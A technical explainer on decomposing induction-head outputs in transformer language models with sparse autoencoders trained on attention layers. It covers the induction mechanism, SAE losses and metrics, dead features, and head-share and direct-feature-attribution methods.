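# Decomposing induction head outputs with sparse autoencoders trained on attention layers

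## Induction heads, and why their outputs need splitting

Induction heads are components of transformer language models that continue repeated text. If token B came right after token A earlier in a passage, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model handles text.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered these heads in a two-layer model and described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that they appear broadly in transformers. They are a common example in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, uses them as a case study three times,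 under feature extraction, circuits and learning dynamics.

A model usually has many induction heads, and the standard test for them shows little about how they differ. One way to find out is to break their outputs into simpler parts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, using small auxiliary networks that express a vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

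### Inside an attention head

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The logits give the probabilities for the next token.

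Two kinds of layer alternate. MLP layers work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. A softmax turns these match scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1 over position $i$ and everything before it. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights:

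$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

This is the z vector. It is shorter than the residual stream, and the layer's output matrix $W_O$ maps it back to full size. In practice the layer joins the z vectors of all its heads end to end, giving the concatenated z, and multiplies once by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals running the heads independently. Cut $W_O$ into one block per head, and

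$$W_O\, z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_h W_O^h\, z^h$$

The attention layer adds its heads' terms into a single vector, and that vector alone doesn't show which head contributed what. In the concatenated z, before this sum, each head's values are still in separate entries.

The experiments often use two models, GPT-2 Small and GELU-2L. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 100 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Each head's z vector has 64 dimensions, so a layer's concatenated z has 768, the same as the residual stream. GELU-2L is a two-layer transformer for research. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so Head 5.1 is the second head in the sixth layer.

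A head's matrices form two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, which determines the attention weights and so where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ matter only through $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so it splits exactly into contributions from single source tokens. However, freezing the patterns doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

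### From "Harry Potter" to the next "Harry"

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some sentences later, "Harry" again, and that each word is one token. To predict "Potter", a head at the second "Harry" has to attend to the earlier "Potter". That is the right position because the token before it is "Harry", but a head compares only the contents of two positions. It cannot use the preceding token unless an earlier layer has already copied information about that token into the position of "Potter". One-layer transformers of the ordinary design therefore never form induction heads.

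Deeper models solve the problem with two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at the first "Potter" then encodes, in separate subspaces, that the current token is "Potter" and that the previous token was "Harry". In a later layer, the induction head builds its keys from the previous token's identity and its queries from the current token's. The query at the second "Harry" therefore matches the key at the first "Potter", since both encode "Harry", and the head attends to that position. Its OV circuit reads the current-token identity there, "Potter", and raises the logit of "Potter" as the next token.

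GPT-2 may also perform induction another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a mechanism that uses position information in GPT-2's residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "Harry" back to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

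The rule does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues checked this with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. On real text, the rule improves predictions on average but sometimes makes them worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the stage of training at which induction heads form. The model got better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

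### Scoring a head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that induction would predict next (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of whatever token it attends to (copying). The attention half yields a convenient number, the induction score: the average attention that a head pays to the token which induction says comes next. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, use a simple version. They draw $L$ random tokens, repeat the block once, and average over the second half:

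$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=L+1}^{2L} A^h_{t,\; t-L+1}$$

Position $t-L+1$ holds the token that followed the first occurrence of the current token. A head that always attended to this position would score 1. Godey and Artzi count every head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head.

The prefix length is the number of consecutive tokens before the predicted token that match their earlier occurrence. It is one in "Harry Potter ... Harry" and two in "young Harry Potter ... young Harry". A head doing short-prefix induction responds when only one token matches, while long-prefix induction requires at least two. A longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating itself, since a single common word like "the" precedes a different noun almost every time.

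Early evidence suggested that prefix length matters. In a replication published alongside the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of an induction head in a two-layer model with an idealised rule. A rule that attended to exact one-token matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

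The induction score on repeated blocks barely reflects this difference. At the $k$th token of the second half, $k$ tokens already match, so only the first position tests a one-token prefix. In a 64-token block, the other 63 scored positions have prefixes of two or more tokens. A head that never responded to one-token matches could therefore score almost as high as a head that always did.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) computes the score on ordinary text instead, but the score misses something else there. The paper describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The OV circuit copies the attended token, here the line break, as it would in any induction head. But the QK circuit matches on the "ee" sound at the end of a line, and a score that checks for identical tokens does not count that as induction.

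### Many heads, one score

Godey and Artzi find 13 to 15 heads above their threshold in ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models, on sequences of 128 tokens. Kissane and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with first observing that language models have many seemingly redundant induction heads, and treat the reason as an open question.

The heads may be redundant. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads. The strongest head alone solved about 98% of cases, as did the other seven together, and removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. A network trained with only one second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly. This suggests that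 the extra heads speed up learning but add little afterwards.

That is good evidence that redundancy can arise, but weak evidence about language models. The task contains only one kind of match, an image against two candidates, so the heads have nothing to specialise in. Singh and colleagues also warn against the common inference that a head does nothing if removing it doesn't hurt performance, since other heads may compensate for its absence. When Godey and Artzi gave their models a separate component for copying earlier tokens, the number of induction heads fell to four. The count therefore depends partly on how much copying the attention layers have to do, which is equally consistent with redundant heads and specialised heads.

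In large models, heads with high prefix-matching scores can do different things. Olsson and colleagues picked out three from a model with 13 billion parameters. One copied text literally and scored 0.75. Another attended to the corresponding word in another language and scored 0.85. The least literal of the three had the highest score, 0.94, and could also match lines of made-up text by category, such as pairing a month and an animal with a different month and animal.

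### Why the head may be the wrong unit

A head can have more than one job, so a single description may not cover everything it does. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had described as counting the width of a line, and found it doing three unrelated things: attending from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year such as 1776 to the initial 1. Interpretability researchers call such a head polysemantic.

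Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small serve more than one purpose. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten autoencoder features most closely associated with it. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The estimate relies on human judgement of a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads. They also tested head 10.2 without using an autoencoder. This head appeared both to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete web addresses. On test texts for each task, removing it hurt the predictions more than removing any other head in its layer.

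Geometry also gives reason to doubt that the individual numbers in a z vector are meaningful. A 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 directions at right angles, but a head may have more than 64 distinct things to write. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more features (the separate properties they represent) by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active together. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the right feature at the right strength. When two are active with strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Elhage and colleagues expected this sort of crowding in the residual stream, since a model has far more neurons and head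 outputs than the stream has dimensions to carry them.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions from examples. Applied to the concatenated z of a layer, it has two parts. The encoder computes an activation for each feature in a large dictionary, by taking the dot product of the input with that feature's encoder vector, adding a bias, and setting negative results to zero. Training favours solutions in which most activations are zero on any given token; the exact recipe belongs to the next section. The decoder then adds up one direction per active feature. In the notation of Kissane and colleagues,

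$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i(z_{\text{cat}})\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(z_{\text{cat}})$$

where $f_i \ge 0$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction, of length 1, and $b$ a constant vector. They feed in the whole layer at once, in place of one head at a time, so that a feature which several heads write together can still come out as one feature.

People have to assign meanings to the directions afterwards, mostly by reading the passages where a feature is most active, and they can be wrong. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the z vector that the dictionary failed to capture. It is never zero in practice, and it can contain something the later layers need even when the features are easy to interpret. Splitting the z vector also can't explain the QK circuit, because z is computed only after the attention pattern has been computed. It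 can reveal what an induction head moved from "Potter" to "Harry", but not what made the two positions match.

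## Training a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer

### What to reconstruct

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the concatenated z vectors of an attention layer's heads, on the layer's output after $W_O$, and on each head's z vector separately. The choice affects which features the SAE learns and how easily one can trace them to heads.

Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the concatenated z. They expected the layer output to give the same features, since it is only a linear transformation of z. But unlike the layer output, the concatenated z keeps the heads in separate entries, so one can split a feature's direction into one slice per head and compare the slices' lengths (the head share). They didn't train a separate SAE for each head because they also wanted to find features that several heads write jointly.

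The expectation of identical features is reasonable, but the two targets do not weigh errors in the same way. If $\hat z$ is the reconstruction of $z$, the squared error in the layer output is

$$\|W_O z - W_O \hat z\|^2 = (z - \hat z)^\top\, W_O^\top W_O\, (z - \hat z)$$

The squared error in the layer output equals $\|z - \hat z\|^2$ only if $W_O$ leaves all lengths unchanged. Suppose $W_O$ maps two orthogonal directions to orthogonal directions, doubling lengths along the first and shrinking lengths along the second to a tenth. An error of size 1 in either direction adds 1 to the loss when the SAE's target is z. When the target is the layer output, the first error adds 4 and the second adds 0.01. An SAE trained on z may therefore use features to represent parts of z that hardly reach the residual stream, while one trained on the layer output will mostly ignore those parts.

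*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this rescaling in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. For any unit vector $e$ in the residual stream, let $v = W_O^\top e$. The variance of the layer output along $e$ is the variance of z along $v/\|v\|$, multiplied by $\|v\|^2$. The first factor comes from the heads and the second from the output matrix. In the directions where the layer output varies least, the drop in variance came mainly from the output matrix.

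In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. Each layer therefore has 24,576 features, the same number that Kissane and colleagues used for most layers, but here the features are divided among the heads in advance.

The gain is that each feature depends on only one attention pattern. If $u$ is the feature's encoder vector and $A_{ti}$ the head's attention from position $t$ to position $i$, then, leaving out the bias, the feature's activation before negative values become zero is

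$$\sum_{i \le t} A_{ti}\; u^\top W_V x_i$$

Friedman and colleagues then use an existing SAE to split the residual stream $x$ into input features with directions $d$. They compute an attention score $d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$ and a value score $u^\top W_V d_k$ for each pair of input features, with $q$ at the current position and $k$ at an earlier one. When both scores are high, the researchers can write a rule that the output feature activates if $k$ occurs earlier and $q$ occurs now. For example, one feature of Head 0.0 is active at "then" in sentences that began with "If". Its highest-scoring pair is a key feature for "If" and a query feature for "then". A feature that several heads write jointly would need a separate attention pattern for each head, and the rule would be harder to state.

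However, these SAEs cannot represent such joint features as single units. Friedman and colleagues leave them to future work. If two induction heads write the same thing, each head's dictionary will contain its own version, and someone has to match the versions afterwards. The joint dictionary is more convenient for comparing the induction heads within a layer.

### The loss

Written out, the encoder and the decoder are

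$$f_i(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top z + c_i), \qquad \hat z = \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + b$$

Here $z$ is the concatenated z, $w_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, $c_i$ its bias, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(z)$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, makes every unit of activation costly, and a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser activations and a worse reconstruction. The directions $d_i$ have to keep length 1. As He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, explain, the network could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate. Halving every activation and doubling every direction would leave $\hat z$ unchanged and cut the penalty in half, without making anything sparser.

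A case with one feature shows why the penalty produces zeros. Let the input be $a$ times the feature's direction, with $a$ positive. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at $f = 0$ if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore removes weak activations, as intended, but it also makes the SAE underestimate stronger ones by $\lambda/2$.

Newer designs separate the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. The JumpReLU SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) learn a separate threshold for each feature. An activation above the threshold keeps its full value, and the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. These designs reconstruct activations more accurately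 at a given sparsity, but they don't seem to make features easier to understand. *Gemma Scope* reproduces ratings from earlier work on Gemma 2 9B, in which people found features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design about equally interpretable.

Kissane and colleagues used the older L1 training method for GPT-2 Small and GELU-2L, closely following the method Anthropic researchers used on an MLP layer in 2023. For Google's Gemma-2B, they used a revised loss that Anthropic published in April 2024.

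### Width, data and context length

The SAEs for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the concatenated z, except those for layers 5 and 7, which have 49,152. The SAEs for GELU-2L and Gemma-2B have 16,384.

Dictionary width matters more for induction than for many other behaviours, because induction features are often specific to one token. In GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict a particular token by induction. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one such feature per token would fill even the wider dictionaries and leave no room for other features. Dictionaries of this size can therefore include induction features for only some tokens, presumably the common ones. A wider dictionary reconstructs better, but its extra features don't necessarily represent anything new. Lieberum and colleagues point to feature splitting,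 in which one feature of a narrow SAE becomes several specialised ones in a wide SAE.

The training data are activations, which researchers collect by running the language model on ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues collected hundreds of millions to billions of activations per SAE, using web pages for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, and a mixture of 80% web text and 20% code for GELU-2L. They shuffled the activations before training because those from neighbouring positions resemble each other. Each SAE for GPT-2 Small took one night to train on a single A100 graphics processor, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of about 0.001. For larger models, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, which took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

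Kissane and colleagues used only 128-token texts, although GPT-2 Small can read 1,024 tokens. The SAE was therefore never trained on an induction example in which the earlier occurrence was more than 127 tokens back. Friedman and colleagues used 64 tokens.

Short contexts also contain a larger share of positions that are easy to reconstruct. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of attention SAEs starts near zero, climbs quickly over the first few tokens, and is almost flat after 100. They suggest that attention is most useful when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on.

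During training, some features stop activating. This is hard to reverse because a feature with an activation of zero on every input gets no gradient. Kissane and colleagues periodically resampled the features that almost never activated, which means they gave them new starting weights. After each resampling, they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it back to normal over 1,000 steps. Friedman and colleagues resampled at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, each time resetting every feature that had been inactive for the last 12,500 steps. The SAE for Gemma-2B was trained without resampling.

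### Sparsity and loss recovered

Two numbers summarise a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Let $L$ be the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. Then

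$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

The loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always outputs zero. Suppose the normal loss is 3.00, zeroing the layer's output raises it to 3.40, and replacing the output with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.06. The loss recovered is then $1 - 0.06/0.40 = 85\%$.

Kissane and colleagues aimed for an L0 of about 20 and about 80% loss recovered, close to the 79% that Anthropic's earlier SAE achieved on an MLP layer. The table below gives their results, and its last two columns show the share of sampled features they could interpret.

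| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
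| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

Layer 5 contains the induction heads 5.1 and 5.5. Its SAE represents a 768-dimensional vector with 20 active features on average and recovers 85% of the loss. Results are similar for layer 6, which also has an induction head. Across GPT-2 Small, the loss recovered ranges from 76% in layer 8 to 99% in layer 0. The SAE for Gemma-2B recovers slightly less than any of the GPT-2 Small SAEs, with more than four times as many active features. This is weak evidence that the method carries over unchanged to larger models. Kissane and colleagues say that limited computing power probably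 kept all their SAEs well short of the best possible trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

The zero baseline inflates these percentages. A layer's output has an average value that later layers have adapted to, and replacing the output with zeros removes this average along with everything specific to the token. An SAE can easily supply the average through its constant vector $b$, even when no feature is active. In the invented example, suppose that replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 3.20. A constant would then score 50% on the formula above. With the average as the baseline, the SAE would recover $1 - 0.06/0.20 = 70\%$ instead of 85%. Kissane and colleagues kept the zero baseline to compare their results with earlier work, and they mention averages or activations from other texts as more principled choices.

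The percentage of loss recovered is also hard to compare between SAEs for different parts of a model. Zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, while zeroing one attention layer usually does limited damage. An SAE on the residual stream can therefore have a higher percentage even if it increases the loss far more. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues advise also reporting the raw loss with and without the SAE.

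The raw increase in loss can hide a poor reconstruction of an attention layer. Lieberum et al., who use it as their main measure, point out that a single attention layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large reconstruction error barely changes the loss. They add a third measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the squared reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the average activation. It was about equal for attention layers, MLP layers and the residual stream, while the increase in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. He et al. report a similar figure, explained variance, but divide by the squared length of the activation itself, which is the error from always predicting zero. One therefore cannot convert one figure into the other unless the average activation is zero.

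All these measures average over ordinary text, where most tokens don't depend on induction. The averages can be good even if the autoencoder reconstructs the induction heads' outputs poorly, so a study of induction should also measure the loss on repeated text.

### How many features people can interpret

For each SAE, Kissane and colleagues drew 30 features at random, and two of the researchers inspected them together. They looked at the 20 passages where each feature was most active, at randomly chosen passages where it was less active, and at the output tokens it promotes, which they estimated by multiplying the feature's direction by $W_O$ and then by the model's final matrix. They also displayed which heads and earlier tokens contributed most. A feature passed if they noticed a clear pattern in all 20 top passages and throughout the weaker ones.

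In layer 5, 24 of 30 features (80%) passed, with a 95% interval of 61% to 92% for the true share. A sample of this size is too small to rank most layers. For example, layer 8 had a pass rate of 60%, but its interval overlaps widely with layer 5's. The average over the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small is more reliable because it covers 360 features. It is 80%, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

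The intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the raters. The raters were judging their own SAEs and did not rate separately, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions. They may have accepted features that respond to several things and missed abstract patterns that are hard to spot in a list of passages.

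The percentages also exclude dead features, which never activated in 100,000 inputs. Layer 5 has 49,152 features in total, and about 80% of the live ones are interpretable.

### Features that never activate

Dead features waste memory and computation, and attention layers seem to be especially prone to them. He et al. wrote that dead features were "rarely an issue" in their SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, so they left out the extra loss term that others use to revive them. Wang et al., a group with several of the same members, later examined those SAEs separately by location in the model, counting a feature as dead if it never activated over 10 million tokens. The SAEs for attention outputs had more dead features than the others in every layer, except in the last two layers, where the SAEs for MLP outputs also had many.

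These are also the places where activations occupy the fewest dimensions. To measure this, Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activation vectors from each place, subtracted the average, and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which say how strongly the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then computed the effective rank:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

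In two dimensions, equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and values in the ratio 9 to 1 give 1.38. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This gap appeared in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss took the strongest 39.1% of dimensions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

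Wang and colleagues suspect that an SAE's initial feature directions match the data poorly. These directions are usually random, and in an attention layer a large part of each one lies in dimensions where the activations barely vary. Such a feature has small dot products with real activations, so it may never be among the top $K$ and never get a gradient. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and they say the cause is unresolved.

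Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting point. They take the strongest singular directions of the data as the columns of a matrix $V$, draw random decoder directions as the rows of $W_D$, and project them:

$$W_D \leftarrow W_D V V^\top, \qquad W_E = W_D^\top$$

The encoder $W_E$ starts as a copy of the decoder, and every feature begins in the part of the space where the data vary, though training can move it elsewhere. With 32,768 features, this initialization left almost no dead features and gave slightly better results than the usual extra loss term.

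At a million features, the projection alone did not keep enough features active, so Wang and colleagues combined it with SparseAdam, a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, so it keeps changing a feature's weights based on outdated gradients after the feature has stopped activating. SparseAdam updates only weights whose current gradient is not zero. Together, the two changes cut the share of dead features in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 87% to below 1% and gave the lowest reconstruction error at that dictionary size.

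At the largest sizes, the extra loss term left fewer dead features than the projection alone, but the reconstruction was worse. Many of the features it revived evidently contributed little to the reconstruction, so having fewer dead features is not a goal in itself.

These measurements are of the layer output. $W_O$ causes much of the loss of dimensions, so SAEs trained on the concatenated z should have less of this problem, though the need for resampling in GPT-2 Small suggests they still have some of it.

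### Dictionaries for larger models

Few people still need to train an attention SAE from scratch. Kissane and colleagues released all of theirs, and three larger suites cover newer models. The most recent is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Suite | Models with attention SAEs | Target | Layers | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base versions | Concatenated z | All | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) |
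| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Layer output | All 32 | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned | Concatenated z | All | 16K and 256K; also 64K in four layers |

Both Gemma Scope suites cover attention layers less fully than the residual stream. In the first Gemma Scope, the SAEs for Gemma 2 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B model are only for the residual stream, as are the largest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, which have a million features.

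For work on induction heads, the autoencoder's training target matters most. Feature directions in the two Gemma suites can be split by head, as Kissane and colleagues intended. Llama Scope's feature directions have no separate slice for each head, but one can still measure how much each head contributes to a feature's activation, because the layer output is a sum over heads.

McDougall and colleagues trained the attention SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 on the heads' outputs before $W_O$, though the file names could suggest otherwise. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for the instruction-tuned 4B model, lists these SAEs under "attn_out" for four selected layers and "attn_out_all" for every layer. The page recommends the four-layer set unless one is tracing a circuit through the whole model. For most purposes, it also recommends a medium sparsity of 30 to 60 active features, which is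 1.5 to 3 times the L0 of the GPT-2 Small dictionary for layer 5.

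## Tracing a feature to heads and source tokens

A trained SAE gives a list of features for a whole attention layer. To study one induction head, researchers must identify which of those features the head contributes to and which earlier tokens supply the information. Kissane and colleagues do this in two ways, one using only the SAE's weights and the other using activations on text.

### Head share

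The decoder direction $d_i$ of a feature has one entry for each entry of the concatenated z. In GPT-2 Small, the first 64 entries belong to the layer's first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on, so the direction falls into 12 slices. The head share of head $h$ is the length of its slice divided by the sum of all the slice lengths:

$$\text{share}_{i,h} = \frac{\|d_{i,h}\|}{\sum_{k} \|d_{i,k}\|}$$

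In an invented example, two heads have slices of length 0.8 and 0.6, and the other slices are zero. Their shares are $0.8/1.4 = 57\%$ and $0.6/1.4 = 43\%$.

If all 12 heads had equal slices, each would have a share of 1/12, or 8.3%. A random direction comes close to this. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, displays the shares for the layer 5 SAE. Feature 1105 there has no known activations, and its share for every head is between 7% and 9%. Feature 19293, an induction feature for the hyphen, has a share of 43% for Head 5.1, 22% for Head 5.5, 10% for Head 5.0, and at most 5% for any other head.

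A head's share understates how concentrated a feature is, because it is computed from the sum of the slices' lengths, whereas the squared length of a vector is the sum of its slices' squared lengths. Head 5.1 has a 43% share of feature 19293, but judging by the rounded shares, its slice accounts for about 74% of the feature's squared length, and the slice for Head 5.5 for about 19%. The other ten slices make up roughly a third of the total share but hardly affect the feature's direction. A cutoff at a share of 50% is therefore stricter than it sounds.

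Calculating head shares takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. The shares can also be used to filter features. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used them to look for induction features in layer 6, which has one known induction head, 6.9. The researchers found 158 features with a share of at least 50% for that head. For each one, they took the token B that the feature promotes most and 200 examples containing it. An induction feature should be inactive at A in the first "AB" and active at A in later ones. Of the 158 features, 117 followed this pattern at least 60% of the time, compared with none in a random sample of features with a share below 20% for Head 6.9.

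The shares also agree with what earlier work found about particular heads without SAEs. In layer 3, features that respond to repeated tokens have unusually large shares for Head 3.0, a known duplicate-token head. Features that continue sequences such as "15, 16" are attributed to Head 9.1, and features that predict a name from earlier in the text are attributed to Heads 9.6 and 9.9. For a feature that lowers the logit of a word already in the text, the top head is 10.7, which other researchers had identified as a copy-suppression head.

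However, the head share measures each slice before the output matrix $W_O$ is applied. If $W_O$ amplifies one head's slice much more than another's, the first head will have a larger effect on the residual stream than its share indicates. Comparing the lengths $\|W_O^h d_{i,h}\|$ would correct for this. Even then, weights alone cannot show which head activated a feature on a particular token.

### Contributions on a single token

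The second method, direct feature attribution (DFA), starts from the encoder. Cutting the encoder vector $w_i$ into one slice per head splits the feature's value at position $t$, before the ReLU, into a sum over heads plus the bias $c_i$:

$$w_i^\top z_t + c_i = \sum_h w_{i,h}^\top z^h_t + c_i$$

Substituting the definition of the z vector, $z^h_t = \sum_s A^h_{ts} v^h_s$, gives

$$w_i^\top z_t + c_i = \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\; w_{i,h}^\top v^h_s \;+\; c_i$$

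Each term in the double sum belongs to one head and one source token, while the bias is not assigned to any head or token. Summing a head's terms over all source tokens gives the DFA by head, and summing a source token's terms over all heads gives the DFA by source position.

When a feature is active, the ReLU leaves its value unchanged, so the contributions from each head and source token, plus the bias, add up exactly to the activation. This holds as long as the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$ stay fixed at the values they had on that text.

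Suppose a feature predicts "Potter" by induction and is active at the second "Harry". With invented numbers for a layer with two heads, the contributions might be:

| | From "Potter" | From all other tokens | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.5 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| Head B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total for the source | 3.9 | −0.1 | 3.8 |

With a bias of −0.8, the activation is 3.0. Most of it comes through Head A, and the main source token is the earlier "Potter". "Potter" contributes more than the total, which is possible because other contributions can be negative.

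The first "Harry" gets almost no credit in this table, but if it were a different name, the heads would probably no longer attend to "Potter" and the feature would be inactive. DFA measures what a head moved under the attention pattern it had. It doesn't predict the effect of editing a source token, because the edit could also change the pattern.

Source tokens can distinguish features whose activations look the same. For example, a duplicate-token feature and an induction feature may both be active at the second "Harry". The duplicate-token feature's main source is the first "Harry", while the induction feature's is the token after that. Kissane and colleagues used this difference to recognise duplicate-token features in layer 3.

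An induction feature is easy to misread without its source tokens. The output tokens that feature 19293 promotes most are the hyphen and its variants, but the automatic explanation on Neuronpedia describes the feature as being about housing and architecture. GPT-4o mini wrote that explanation from pairs of tokens and activations.

For SAEs trained on the layer output, such as those in Llama Scope, head $h$ contributes $u_i^\top W_O^h z^h_t$, where $u_i$ is the feature's encoder vector.

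### When weights and activations disagree

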